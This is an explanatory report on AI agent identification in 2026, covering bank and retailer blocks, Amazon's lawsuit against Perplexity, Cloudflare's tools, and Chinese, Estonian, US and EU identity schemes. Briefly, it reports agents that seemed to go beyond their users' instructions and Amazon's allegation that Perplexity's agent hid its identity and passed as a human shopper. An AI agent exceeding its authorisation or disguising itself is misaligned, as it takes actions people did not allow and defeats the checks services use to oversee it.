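On 13 October Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, told investors that the bank would not let in "just any outside agent". The bank blocks agents that log in with a customer's password, according to *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026). Customers can still share their account data through open banking providers, which pass it to other companies with their consent. Charles Schwab and Morgan Stanley also block agents, and Bank of America and Citi restrict them.

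Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that banks had found agents in customers' accounts, usually because the customer had handed over a password. Most banks require customers to log in themselves, so an agent logging in breaks their rules even if the customer allowed it. Some agents also seemed to go beyond their instructions. One executive said the bank struggled to tell agents apart, or to tell authorized agents from ones that had broken in. These reports come from unnamed sources, and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not seen rogue agents on its platforms.

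Signed requests and delegation credentials would address much of that executive's complaint, but neither would stop an authorized agent from misreading an instruction and sending the rent to the wrong account. JPMorgan's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, also objected to agents that use shared login details and read the screen to move money, according to InternetUA's *Обмеження та заборони. Сайти блокують ШІ-агентів через ризики для безпеки та бізнесу* (2026), a Ukrainian report. He warned that customers who share their passwords may be liable for what the agent does. Signed requests would not satisfy him if the agent still used the customer's password.

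Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Customers leave a lot of money in accounts that pay no interest, and an agent could move it to accounts that do. Huxiu's *银行封杀AI Agent，不是怕被盗，是怕1.6万亿存款被AI搬家* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the Financial Times, reports that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in such deposits. Paying 1.5% interest on all of it would cost the banks another $24 billion a year. That is an upper limit, since customers keep much of the money there to pay bills, but paying interest on even a tenth of it would cost $2.4 billion a year. An ID doesn't address this concern, because an agent with valid credentials could move the money just as efficiently.

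### Amazon, Yelp and the airlines

Amazon blocked Meta's AI agent, Muse, even though it knew that Meta operated it. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported on 20 September that Amazon had asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse entirely and then blocked the agent, citing security, privacy and transparency. Meta had refused to stop Muse from using the site, according to *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent* (Kitson, 2026). By mid-October, users reported that Grok, Dots and Instinct's agent could not use Amazon either.

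Better identification might have resolved Amazon's complaint about transparency, but it would not have removed the company's other objections. Amazon also earns money from advertising that an agent can ignore, and it has its own agent, Buy for Me, which buys other brands' products on their sites. Even so, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has told investors that the company expects to work with outside agents over time, according to MediaPost's *Amazon To Perplexity Agents*. If it does, an operator would probably need both an ID and a contract.

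Yelp already admits only agents that pay for its data licensing programme. It needs to recognise the ones that have paid, but an ordinary API key would be enough for that. EBay also requires permission, and its rules prohibit unauthorised agents from buying for people. Policies can differ even between companies in the same business. According to Huxiu, Booking has chosen to refuse agents, while Expedia has chosen to cooperate with them.

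It is unclear whether Delta deliberately blocks agents. The Verge reported that the airline was preventing them from booking tickets. According to InternetUA, Delta told TechCrunch that it had no integration for outside agents to book through, but did not confirm that it deliberately blocked particular ones. United explicitly banned agents in November. Airlines also sell upgrades, bags and seats during booking, and an agent that goes straight to the cheapest acceptable fare gives them fewer chances to do so.

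In all these cases, identification may be necessary but not sufficient for access. A service that wants to charge agents, or admit only its partners, has to know which agent it is dealing with, but it can still refuse an agent it has identified.

### Agents that get in

Meta responded to Amazon's block by making deals with other retailers, including Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy, to let Muse shop on their sites. Shopify also opened its network of online shops to agents. Neely reports that Meta argues to the remaining sites that turning away a personal agent also turns away the customer behind it. This is a good argument for a shop that wants more customers, but a weaker one for Amazon, whose customers can easily open the site themselves.

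In August, Scalable Capital, a German bank, let customers connect ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to its investment platform. The assistants could analyse a portfolio, set up savings plans and place trades that the customer approved, but they could not make payments or withdraw money. Unlike the American bans, this approach allowed agents but limited the harm they could do, instead of relying on knowing who ran them.

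Muse's access to Walmart comes from an agreement between two large companies. A cryptographic signature makes such an agreement easier to enforce because it lets Walmart tell the real Muse from an imitation. But it is much less useful to a start-up that has no agreement and that Walmart may never have heard of.

### Agents caught by mistake

Even a deal does not guarantee an agent access to a site. According to InternetUA, Muse ran into checks on Walmart's site that ask visitors to confirm they are human, although the checks were not designed to keep Muse out. *Why Some Websites Are Blocking AI Agents From Accessing The Web* (Parvez, 2026) likewise lists agents that filters mistake for scrapers, programs that copy a site's content in bulk.

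An ID would help most in this case, because the service wants to let the agent in. If Walmart's filter verified the signatures that Meta now puts on some of Muse's requests, and had a rule to admit Muse, the agent would not have to prove that it was human. Meta has to sign the requests, and Walmart's filter has to act on the signatures. Until both happen, the user loses some time when the filter blocks Muse by mistake, but a person can take over and finish the order.

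### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The main court case about an agent that allegedly did not identify itself began in November 2025, when Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity under state and federal laws against computer hacking. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an agent that can log in to a user's Amazon account, look for products and buy them. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves, for example in the User-Agent string, and restrict them to the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Amazon alleged that Comet broke both rules, that Amazon could not tell Comet's activity from a human customer's, and that Perplexity had refused to stop when asked.

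Perplexity replied that it acts with its users' permission, and it accused Amazon of caring more about showing people ads and sponsored results than about working with agents. Amazon does have a business reason to object to Comet, but its complaint about disclosure may still be valid.

The courts have so far ruled only on whether Perplexity had to stop while the case continued:

| Date | What happened |
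|---|---|
| 9 March 2026 | A district court temporarily barred Comet's agent from making purchases on Amazon |
| 4 August 2026 | The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled that order |
| Later in August | Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless" |
| 10 September 2026 | The Ninth Circuit left its August ruling in place |

The appeals court thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that Comet had "accessed" its servers in breach of the hacking laws, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. The court reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports that the court also said the ban "would impair consumer choice". The underlying dispute was still unresolved in early November.

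The court's September ruling in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity concerned a temporary order and one kind of claim, so Rijo (2026) goes too far in concluding, in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, that no statute lets retailers bar traffic from AI agents. The ruling also left Amazon free to block agents by technical means, and Amazon's block on Muse became public ten days later.

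The ruling removes some of the legal pressure to use agent IDs, at least for now. Hacking law is harder to use against an operator that hides its agent if the operator does not "access" the site. But if users are the ones accessing the site, they may also be breaking its terms, much as Barnum wants bank customers to take responsibility for the agents they let in.

The case also weakens the premise that services treat unidentified agents worse. Amazon says Comet got into customers' accounts without identifying itself and looked like a human shopper, while Amazon blocked Muse, whose operator it knew. An agent that identifies itself to a service that doesn't want agents only makes itself easier to block. Operators will therefore have a reason to sign their agents' requests to Walmart but leave those to Amazon unsigned.

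### Cloudflare's place in the middle

Many sites rely on a supplier such as Cloudflare to sort their visitors. Cloudflare's verified bots programme vets bots that disclose who they are and what they do, and separates them from malicious ones. On 30 September 2026, Cloudflare offered site owners tools to see which agents visit, decide which ones to admit and charge them for access (*The Internet has a second audience*, 2026). In November it added controls for personal agents such as Muse and Dots. A site can now, for instance, block some agents only on pages with advertisements.

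These controls let each site set its own rule, so they do not make an ID compulsory by themselves, but Cloudflare's default settings apply where the owner never chooses one.

On 4 August 2026, Cloudflare also announced an ID service, cloudflare.pay. It gives a user a permanent web address that software can read. The user can assign the address to several agents, and a shop can check that an agent acts for that user. The address identifies a customer more than an agent, so two agents that share it would look like the same customer. Roberts (2026) reports in *Cloudflare just launched a permanent ID tool and wallet for AI shopping* that users may remain pseudonymous. Manic (2026) notes in *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* that the identity feature is optional. The wallet announced with it uses x402, an open protocol that lets software pay for data or web pages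 as it uses them. A site that only requires payment may not need to identify the payer.

On 5 November Cloudflare published *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), which calls for going further. It lists 14 problems that agents cause, from disputed purchases to articles that agents read without anyone seeing an advertisement, and argues that websites bear nearly all the costs. Its central rule is that users and sites should keep the same relationship and responsibilities whether or not the user acts through an agent. If a customer abuses a shop through Muse, for example, the shop should be able to act against that customer as if they had visited directly. The paper argues that the agent's operator should be answerable too, because an agent can do things that no person could, such as working around the clock on many tasks at once.

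The Trusted Agent Delegation coalition is meant to turn these ideas into standards. The paper focuses on agents that run on an operator's computers. It separately covers agents that run on the user's own machine, where there is no operator in between.

Cloudflare argues that sites can't simply go on blocking agents. A site could once turn away visitors who used a VPN, a service that hides a user's IP address, and ask them to switch it off, but Cloudflare thinks this stops working when most visitors are agents. As Rijo points out, the paper gives no date for that and no figure for current agent traffic. In autumn 2026, JPMorgan and Amazon evidently thought they could still block agents.

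Cloudflare has a commercial interest in the outcome. It sells sites the tools to recognise, refuse and charge agents. *Everything we launched during Agents Week*, by Jones, Samborski and Liao, describes what it also sells developers to build and run agents, including a browser designed for agents. Cloudflare would therefore benefit greatly if every agent carried an ID and many paid for access, but not if sites blocked all agents. The 14 problems it describes may still be real, but its case would be easier to assess if it said how often they occur and who else has joined the coalition.

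Meta and Sierra, an AI customer service company, are developing a rival plan called Poppy, a protocol for how a personal agent identifies itself, gets the customer's permission and deals with a business. Meta mentioned Poppy when Fortune asked what Muse would do if more banks shut agents out. The blocks therefore give at least one large operator a reason to promote IDs, even though nobody has promised to lift a block in return.

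### Card payments

Visa and Mastercard require registration for their own agent protocols. They have an interest similar to Cloudflare's, because an agent makes no card payment if a shop turns it away.

Agents can also pay without registering. Muse opens its own browser and completes purchases with a card number generated for each transaction, according to PPC Land's *meta puts an ai agent that buys things inside whatsapp us only*. An agent that enters such a number on an ordinary checkout page may not need an agent ID, provided the shop lets it reach the page. Identification is also optional in the payment toolkit described in mpp.dev's *mppx identity support*, which can sign requests with either Web Bot Auth or Visa's protocol, but only if the developer configures it.

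Unless the card networks close this gap, for instance by shifting liability as they did with chip cards, agent IDs are further from becoming mandatory for payments than the networks' power would suggest.

### How many agents identify themselves

Cloudflare is well placed to count signed requests because it checks them for many sites, but the traffic figures it gave in 2026 don't count them. In August its strategy chief said bots made up about 57% of web traffic. That figure includes search engines, scrapers and attackers as well as AI agents, and it doesn't separate signed requests from unsigned ones. The 21.9% in Otsuka and colleagues' survey is about how organisations treat their own agents, so it is weak evidence of what those agents show to a website.

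Any future figure will also need careful reading, because the share of traffic that is signed can differ greatly from the share of operators that sign. Suppose one large operator sends 900 requests and signs them all, while nine small ones send 100 between them and sign none. 90% of the traffic is signed, but only one operator in ten signs. A service that blocked unsigned agents would lose little business but shut out nine of the ten operators. Meta signs only some of Muse's traffic, which complicates the count further because one agent can be in both groups.

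### Where an ID is compulsory in practice

Muse launched on 8 September, about five weeks before Meta was found to be signing any of its requests. During that time it browsed and shopped, so an agent could evidently do a good deal without a signature. The position varied by activity:

| Activity in autumn 2026 | Was an ID compulsory in practice? |
|---|---|
| Reading public web pages | Generally not, though some sites' terms demand one |
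| Buying from a shop that welcomes agents | No, but an unrecognised agent may hit a CAPTCHA |
| Using a card network's agent protocol | Yes, but agents can pay in other ways |
| Reading account data at a large American bank | Close to it, for operators |
| Moving money at a bank that blocks agents | An ID was not enough |
| Buying on Amazon or booking with United | An ID was not enough |

Operators of AI agents come closest to being required to identify themselves when they want bank account data. Muse users can connect their accounts through Plaid, a financial technology company, so Meta gets the data without logging in as the customer. An operator that wanted to stay unknown to companies like Plaid would have to log in with customers' passwords, and JPMorgan blocks such logins when it detects them. Users could instead download a statement and give it to the agent themselves, which is tolerable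 once a year for a tax return but not for a product that promises to watch their spending every day.

Requirements for agents that move money could change fastest. Banks now refuse these agents whether or not they carry an ID, but several executives told Mills that they would have to compromise because customers will want to use agents. If a bank began admitting only agents that proved who ran them and what the customer had allowed, an ID would immediately become compulsory for that task. Operators would probably welcome the requirement, because the bank would then admit agents it now refuses.

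## What governments plan for agent IDs

A bank can require agent IDs for its own customers by changing its login rules, but a government can require them across a whole country. In June 2026, China released a voluntary standard for agents' identity codes and announced on the same day that it would later make the part covering the codes mandatory. Estonia has drafted a voluntary code for agents that act for individuals. The United States has mostly produced guidance. The European Union requires AI systems to disclose that they are AI, which is a different duty from carrying an ID.

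### How China's identity codes work

On 8 May 2026, three Chinese government bodies published a policy on AI agents, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. The policy proposed to "explore" registration platforms that would manage agents' digital identities and hold information about their developers and compliance certificates. It didn't specify whether anyone would have to register.

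Seven weeks later the national standards authority released GB/Z 185, a series of seven documents on how agents identify, find and work with each other. The prefix GB/Z marks technical guidance, which companies may ignore, while GB alone marks a mandatory standard. Two of the seven parts cover identity. They set out the following process, according to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026):

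1. A registration service provider verifies the agent.
2. The provider opens an account for the agent, allocates it an identity code and issues its credentials. Each code belongs to a single agent.
3. Before two agents deal with each other, each authenticates the other.
4. The credentials and the result of that check determine what the agent making the request may do.
5. The provider can later update, suspend, reactivate or revoke the agent's identity.

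Suppose a Chinese travel company registers its booking agent. When a customer asks for a flight, the booking agent contacts an airline's agent, and each checks the other's credentials before they discuss fares. If the booking agent starts making thousands of false reservations, the provider can suspend its ID code. The agent will then fail the check at every airline that follows the standard, including ones it has never contacted.

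Web Bot Auth has nothing like this, because operators publish their own keys. The Chinese design puts a registrar in charge, much as Visa and Mastercard do for shopping agents. But a registrar that can shut out fraudsters everywhere could also shut out an honest operator, by mistake or under political pressure.

The disruption a suspension causes depends on what counts as one agent, which the ministry's explanation doesn't define. If a company's 100,000 customers all use an agent with one code, suspending that code stops the agent for all of them. A code for each session, as Chan and colleagues proposed, would allow a provider to stop one faulty session. But an operator with a million users who each opened one session a day would need 365 million codes a year, and the provider would have to verify each one. Codes are more likely to go to products. That would make registration manageable,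 but a code would not show which copy of an agent took a given action.

The standards also cover only agents' dealings with each other and their calls to outside tools. A personal agent that fills in the form on an airline's ordinary web page has no agent on the other side to authenticate it.

### From guidance to obligation

At the June press conference, Zhu Meina, an official at the standards authority, announced that the authority would turn the identity-code standards into mandatory national standards "in due course" (Ma, 2026, *中国发布首个智能体互联国家标准体系*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). Zhu gave no date. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, a summary for European organisations following Chinese standards, adds that the authority first wants to recruit pilot organisations and collect enough feedback from them.

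Zhu explained that the industry was still at an early stage. Guidance can allow several technical approaches and leaves companies room to experiment, while a mandatory standard could force them all to adopt a design that turns out to be bad. More than 70 companies, universities and research institutes had helped write the series, and over 50 companies were testing it by the end of June.

In July, providers issued a first batch of more than 2,000 codes to agents in key industries, according to Yicai's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026). This shows that the system can issue codes, but 2,000 is very few for a country whose government wants agents in factories, hospitals and public offices. The figure also doesn't show how many services check the codes. If none do, there is no pressure to get one.

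Several later steps concerned agents but did not make the codes mandatory:

- In July the authorities approved work on a mandatory standard for the security of agents offered to the public, according to Xinhua's *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026). It is meant to address risks such as data leaks, misuse of tools and agents that depart from their user's intentions. This is a separate project from the identity codes.
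- In October a state research academy, CAICT, began trial operation of its own identity network for agents and invited companies, universities and developers to apply, as Securities Times' *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入* (2026) reports.
- On 4 November CAICT, Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi and others launched a voluntary pact on agents. One of its eight measures is to establish ways to verify agents, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026).

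CAICT's network may complicate the plan. In early July, after the release of GB/Z 185, China had still not settled on one protocol for identifying agents, according to Han Xia, a senior adviser to the industry ministry quoted in Yicai's *智能体互联网从概念走向落地* (2026). It is unclear whether registering with CAICT now will satisfy a later mandatory standard.

#### What "mandatory" could mean

Chinese law forbids companies to sell or provide products and services that don't meet a mandatory standard. A mandatory standard for identity codes could require every agent to have a code, or it could require only that any code an agent has follow the official format. Under the narrower version, a hobbyist could still run an agent without a code.

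SESEC expects something close to the broader version, warning that all agents operating in China may soon need an identifier that follows the Chinese standard, which would affect foreign companies' access to the market. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) likewise describes a unified framework for all AI agents, citing the state broadcaster. Zhu's reported remarks don't make clear which version is planned.

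The May policy suggests a middle course. For sensitive sectors, it proposes that regulators decide where companies may use agents and apply measures such as filing requirements, tests and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, it relies mainly on companies' own assessments and rules set by platforms and industry bodies. If the government applied the same division to identity codes, a hospital's agent would need one long before an agent that recommends films would.

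China's plan supports the prediction that voluntary IDs become compulsory, but not the usual explanation for it. When officials announced that the codes would become mandatory, the codes were not common practice and services had not started to distrust agents without them. From the start, the government planned to require the codes, and it is using the voluntary period to test the design.

The announcement also makes voluntary adoption harder to interpret. A company that expects to need a code in two years may prefer to build its software around one now, much as Android developers registered before Google's deadline. Some companies in the pilots may like the standard, while others may only be preparing for the obligation.

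### Estonia's agent code

Estonia announced its plan for agent ID codes a week before China released its standards. Its government said the codes would help people and companies automate work without giving an agent access to all their data, according to Euronews' *Estonia creates AI ‘ID codes’ to govern autonomous agents* (2026). Estonia is a natural place to try this because its residents already use digital identities to sign documents and deal with public offices.

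Estonia's draft law would let a person register an extra code for an agent that acts for them. A shared register would link the code to the person, so authorities could check whom the agent was acting for. The government originally planned to let individuals and companies register several agents each. By October it had narrowed this to one agent per individual and intended to see how that worked before going further, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026).

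Starting small limits the damage if the system fails, but it leaves out many of the cases that most need an ID. An accounting firm whose agents file returns for hundreds of clients could not register any of those agents. Someone who used one agent for taxes and another for shopping would have to choose which one to register.

#### Cybernetica's objections

Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent the government 11 pages of comments. It called the draft incomplete and contradictory, warned that it could be dangerous in its current form, and advised ministries not to approve it.

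Arne Ansper, a development manager at the company, argued that registration alone would not make an agent secure. The agent would have to prove its identity and sign as securely as people do with Estonia's ID card or its mobile equivalents. Agents with broad authority but weaker protection would lower the security of the whole system.

This objection is convincing because a code in a register is only an identifier. Suppose Mari registers an agent, and a fraudster sends its code to a pension office with a request to change Mari's bank account. The office looks up the code, finds Mari's name and may conclude that the request is genuine. Without the register, it might have been more careful. To prevent this, Mari's agent would have to sign its requests with a key that the fraudster doesn't have.

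A code also can't keep an agent away from most of Mari's data, as the government promised to do in June. That requires a rule about what the agent may see and software that enforces it. A delegation credential could record that the agent may read her tax records but not her medical ones, while the code would show only that the agent is hers.

Liina Vahtras, the economy and industry minister, cited agents that buy flights with a customer's card details as a reason for the state to regulate them. Vahtras also said that the codes would not give agents their own identities, but would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name. This aim is sensible, because an office that receives a form from Mari's account would know whether Mari or her software had filled it in, provided the agent used the code. But it doesn't address Ansper's worry, which was about forged or badly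 protected codes, not the status of agents.

The State Chancellery was the only government body to approve the draft by the deadline for comments. No ministry did, so the plan was still a contested draft in late October.

The code would be voluntary, and the reported plan includes no penalty for agents without one. But if the tax office and the health service began to accept only agents with a code, it would become compulsory in practice, without a new law, for anyone who relied on an agent to deal with them. The limit of one agent per person would then matter much more.

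### Guidance, procurement and law in the United States

The American government's most developed work on agent identity comes from NIST, which publishes technical standards and advice. In February 2026 it issued a concept paper asking for comments on a project to show how organisations could apply existing identity standards to software and AI agents. A bank can apply this kind of work more easily to the agents it runs than to a stranger's agent that tries to log in.

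In May, the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand (the Five Eyes intelligence alliance) published joint guidance on agents. Ignoring such guidance is not illegal, but an organisation that does so may have to explain why to customers or a court after a security breach.

Procurement rules have more force because they are conditions for selling to the government. A government department could refuse to buy any agent that didn't have its own ID. A company that added IDs to win the contract might then give all its customers the same product, but a company that sold only to private customers could ignore the rule. The 2008 order that made American government agencies sign their domain names had little effect elsewhere, so a procurement rule for agents might not spread on its own either.

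Only a law could bind every operator or service. An American intelligence official has called for agents to have "birth certificates", and Senator Mark Warner has planned a bill, but neither creates a legal duty. The comparison with birth certificates is also limited, because they record someone's origin, and an airline, for example, needs to know who is running an agent today and what that agent may buy.

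The United States can move quickly from advice to law, as it did with caller ID signatures. Congress was responding to a nuisance that most voters experienced, and a technical standard was ready to use. But agents don't yet have a settled standard for delegation, so if Congress required one now, it would have to choose between unfinished designs or leave the choice to a regulator.

### Why the EU's duty to disclose is not an ID

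Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to mark AI output. It also requires them to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. This second duty doesn't apply where that would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, or to some systems that the law authorises for fighting crime.

Suppose an agent phones a hotel in Vienna to ask about a late check-in. It meets this duty if it begins by telling the receptionist that it is an AI assistant. But 500 agents could say the same thing, so the statement would not help the hotel work out which of them had made a false booking. The receptionist also cannot check the statement, although few people would have a reason to lie about being an AI.

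An agent can also have an ID and still break the disclosure rule in Article 50, which protects the person reading the message. If the agent sends the hotel a signed message, the hotel's server may verify the operator while the receptionist sees only text that seems to come from a guest.

The European Commission goes somewhat further in its guidelines, where it expects an agent to disclose whom it acts for. But the hotel can't verify a name at the top of an email. The Act doesn't require the agent to prove whom it acts for, and it doesn't give each agent a number or an entry in a register. The Act does provide for a database of high-risk AI systems, but each entry describes a system, which may run as thousands of agents.

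### The plans compared

| Plan | Who must register | Who holds the register | What it reveals | What happens to an unregistered agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, current guidance | Nobody | Registration service providers | Which agent it is, through a code linked to an account | It can't authenticate itself to agents that follow the standard |
| China, once mandatory | Undecided, possibly every agent in the country | Probably the same providers | Probably the same | Offering it may be illegal |
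| Estonia's draft | Nobody, though individuals may register one agent | A shared register that authorities can check | The person behind the agent | No penalty in the reported plan |
| US and Five Eyes guidance | Nobody | No common register | Depends on the system an organisation chooses | Nothing |
| EU duty to disclose | Nobody | No register of agents | That the system is an AI | Nothing, but its provider must still ensure disclosure |

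A Chinese code identifies the agent, so that others can recognise it and a provider can suspend it, whereas the Estonian code identifies the person behind the agent. This makes the Estonian code more useful for deciding who is responsible for a form, but also more revealing. When a company runs one agent for many customers, the Chinese code discloses little about any of them. When someone runs an agent at home, the Chinese code may reveal about as much as the Estonian one, because an account for the agent would probably lead to its owner.

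These differences will matter when agents deal with businesses in other countries. Suppose Mari's agent wants to buy a ticket from a Chinese airline's agent. The airline would not recognize her Estonian code and would expect a Chinese code and credentials. Mari's agent would need a second registration with a Chinese provider, which might not accept a foreign individual. It could instead use the airline's website for people, if the site allowed agents.

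China is trying to persuade others to adopt its design. It has published the series in English, plans Russian and Arabic versions, and wants to promote it in Southeast Asia. SESEC thinks China is highly likely to propose its agent protocols to international standards bodies. If those bodies accepted the identity codes, Mari might need only one registration. Countries would still have to agree on whose registrars to trust and whether a suspension in one country should apply in the others.

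## Who is shut out or exposed, and how schemes can let them in

Mari at least has an Estonian code to show the Chinese airline, but other people may have no ID that any service accepts, because they run their own software, use an unusual phone, lack a suitable account or can't safely reveal who they are.

Researchers have measured this kind of exclusion among people. In Jharkhand, for example, legitimate families lost their rations because of Aadhaar checks. There is much less evidence for agents, and nobody seems to have published a count of the people or agents that ID requirements have turned away. Some companies have written entry rules that certain groups would clearly fail. There are also many predictions of exclusion, and some reports of blocking that don't include how many people it affects.

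| Group | What stops them | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People who run their own agents | A list of approved agents may favour those with heavy traffic to many sites | A written rule, since relaxed |
| Small developers | They have to pass a review by the company that keeps the list | The company's own account |
| Archives and researchers | They must obey each site's wishes, or can't do their work if they identify themselves | A written rule, and predictions |
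| Disabled people who rely on automation | Bot detectors treat signs of automation as suspicious | Prediction from how detectors work |
| People without an accepted phone, account or document | They can't get the proof that a service wants | Written rules for phones, otherwise predictions |
| People who need anonymity | Sites block VPNs or demand a login | Reports without counts |

### Getting onto a list of approved agents

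Cloudflare, for example, exempts the bots in its verified directory from its usual bot challenges, so a listing spares an operator many of the checks that stop agents by mistake. Cloudflare says that since July 2026 the verified category has also included agents that sign their requests on behalf of many users.

Cloudflare's older *Verified Bots Policy* required a bot to make more than 1,000 requests a day across several domains, so that Cloudflare could find it in its traffic samples. A 2024 copy of the policy also excluded bots that crawled only one site. Suppose a retired teacher runs a harmless agent at home that opens five pages on each of three railway sites every hour. It sends 3 × 5 × 24 = 360 requests a day and would have to send almost three times as many to qualify.

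Cloudflare's current *Verified bots* rules set no such number. An operator must identify the bot honestly, for example with Web Bot Auth, and the bot must behave well. This is fairer to small operators, though it is unclear whether Cloudflare would list an agent with a single user. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, a critique of an earlier version of the programme, complained that Cloudflare removed agents from the list when their traffic went quiet, which would affect someone who uses an agent only to plan a yearly holiday.

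Small developers also had trouble finding out what had happened to their applications. Laxman concedes in Cloudflare's post *BotBase for Operators* that operators called the process a "black box". Until 28 August 2026 they could get an answer only by emailing support, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare bot submissions grow 7 times since 2023 as review turns automatic* (2026). Software now checks for duplicates, tests each bot's proof of identity and passes doubtful cases to staff. Laxman promises rejected operators a reason and steps to fix the problem, but according to Cloudflare's help page, the dashboard doesn't show the reason and operators have to ask support for it.

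An agent that isn't on the list can still visit any site whose owner allows it. But since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has by default blocked agents, though not search crawlers, from pages with advertisements on new domains. The rule applies to agents in general, so it can block listed agents too.

Large archives and libraries can have their bots verified. Cloudflare has categories for them and gives the Internet Archive and the Library of Congress as examples. But verified bots must obey robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner lists pages that bots should avoid. A company could use this file to keep an archive from saving a page it planned to delete. Verification also doesn't help researchers who need a shop to treat their bot as an anonymous shopper, like Consumer Reports in Gillmor's example.

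### Phones that a manufacturer has to approve

Google's withdrawn Web Environment Integrity proposal was a form of device attestation, proof from a manufacturer that a device and its software are approved. Google is now testing another such check for websites. When a visitor does something that looks risky, such as placing a suspicious order, the site can show a QR code to scan with a phone, according to heise online's *Google's new reCAPTCHA*. To pass, an Android phone needs a recent version of Google Play Services, software that some privacy-focused versions of Android leave out. Doctorow (2026), in *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible*, objects that companies will be able to block people who chose those versions to avoid trackers and ads. For now, Google calls the check experimental and offers visual and audio puzzles to anyone who can't complete it. Phone apps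 have used a similar check for longer, and Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026) lists it as a consumer problem.

The QR code would also defeat the purpose of some agents. Someone may use an agent because they can't easily hold a phone up to a screen. If the agent runs on a rented server, it has no phone to scan the code with, so the user would have to do the kind of task they had delegated.

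IAB (2023), a statement from the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the internet's technical design for the IETF, distinguishes attestation from logging in. People can log in with any software that supports the login method, whereas attestation limits which software they may use. The board accepts attestation for services that restrict access on purpose. It objects to requiring attestation for services that are open to everyone, because this would tie people to a few products and hamper those who audit software, measure the internet or look for security flaws.

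The board recommends that attestation be optional, with "a clear backup behavior" when it isn't possible. Google's visual and audio puzzles are one such backup, but they may not last. Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) reports that bots now solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than people do. Site owners who know this have little reason to keep the puzzles, and if they drop them, people without an approved phone would no longer be able to get in.

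The Confidential Computing Consortium (2023), an industry group, replied by asking the board to amend its statement, partly because the title condemned attestation without qualification and might put companies off useful security technology. The title is too broad, but the statement supports attestation for restricted services, so it wouldn't stop a company from checking the laptops that connect to its internal network.

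### What people reveal when they comply

People who can get an ID may lose privacy by using it, because services can combine what they learn, as Flanagan warns. Suppose an agent shows the same ID to a pharmacy, a housing site and a job board. A data broker that buys all three sets of records could tell that the same person needs medicine and may want to move and change jobs. If the agent also passes on the instruction "ground floor, under 700 euros, before my contract ends in March", the housing site can guess the person's mobility, budget and employment.

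A different ID for each service would stop services from linking visits by ID, though they could still link them by email address, card number or IP address. Cloudflare is experimenting with forwarding information about the user behind a shared agent, so that sites can act against that person alone. If that information were the same on every site, every user of the agent would be easier to track.

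According to Mozilla, people who use private browsing, VPNs and similar protections against tracking already face registration walls, block pages and endless CAPTCHAs. Cloudflare's older policy had a separate route for proxies, which pass on other people's traffic, but it excluded free VPNs. A person hiding from a violent partner might therefore have found it harder to browse privately if they couldn't afford a paid VPN.

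### How a service can trust someone it can't identify

An anonymous credential is a proof that its holder belongs to an approved group or passed a check, without saying which member it is. The best-known system is Privacy Pass, which Cloudflare has accepted since 2019. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) describes four roles:

- The attester checks something about the visitor, such as whether they solved a CAPTCHA.
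- The issuer relies on that check and signs a batch of tokens.
- The holder, usually the visitor's browser, keeps the tokens and decides when to use one.
- The service decides which issuers to trust, and accepts a token instead of giving the visitor another CAPTCHA.

The issuer signs each token without seeing it, for example with a blind signature. An example with small numbers can show how this works. Each calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 33.

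1. The issuer publishes the numbers 33 and 3, and keeps the number 7 secret.
2. The holder chooses a token, 5, and a random number, 2, to disguise it. The holder sends 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7.
3. The issuer signs by raising this to its secret power. 7⁷ leaves 28, which it sends back.
4. The holder divides by 2 to remove the disguise and gets the signature, 14.
5. The service receives the token 5 and the signature 14. It checks that 14³ = 2,744 leaves 5, which matches the token.

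The issuer saw only 7 and 28, and the service saw only 5 and 14. They can't match the two pairs even if they compare records, because other tokens could have produced the same request. For example, a holder with the token 2 and the random number 26 would also have sent 7. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, because anyone could work out the secret number with numbers this small.

This protects only the token. If the visitor logs in, or keeps the same IP address throughout, the service can recognise them anyway.

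Privacy Pass tokens are also hard to withdraw. If a holder has 100 tokens and starts attacking a site after using two, the site can't cancel the other 98, because it can't tell whose they are. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for ACT* (2026) describes a newer design to fix this. The holder has one credential at a time and has to hand it over to use it. The service then returns a new one, or ends the holder's access by not returning one. The credential can also contain a hidden balance, which the service can raise or lower while learning only whether it is high enough.

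### PACT, the plan backed by browser makers

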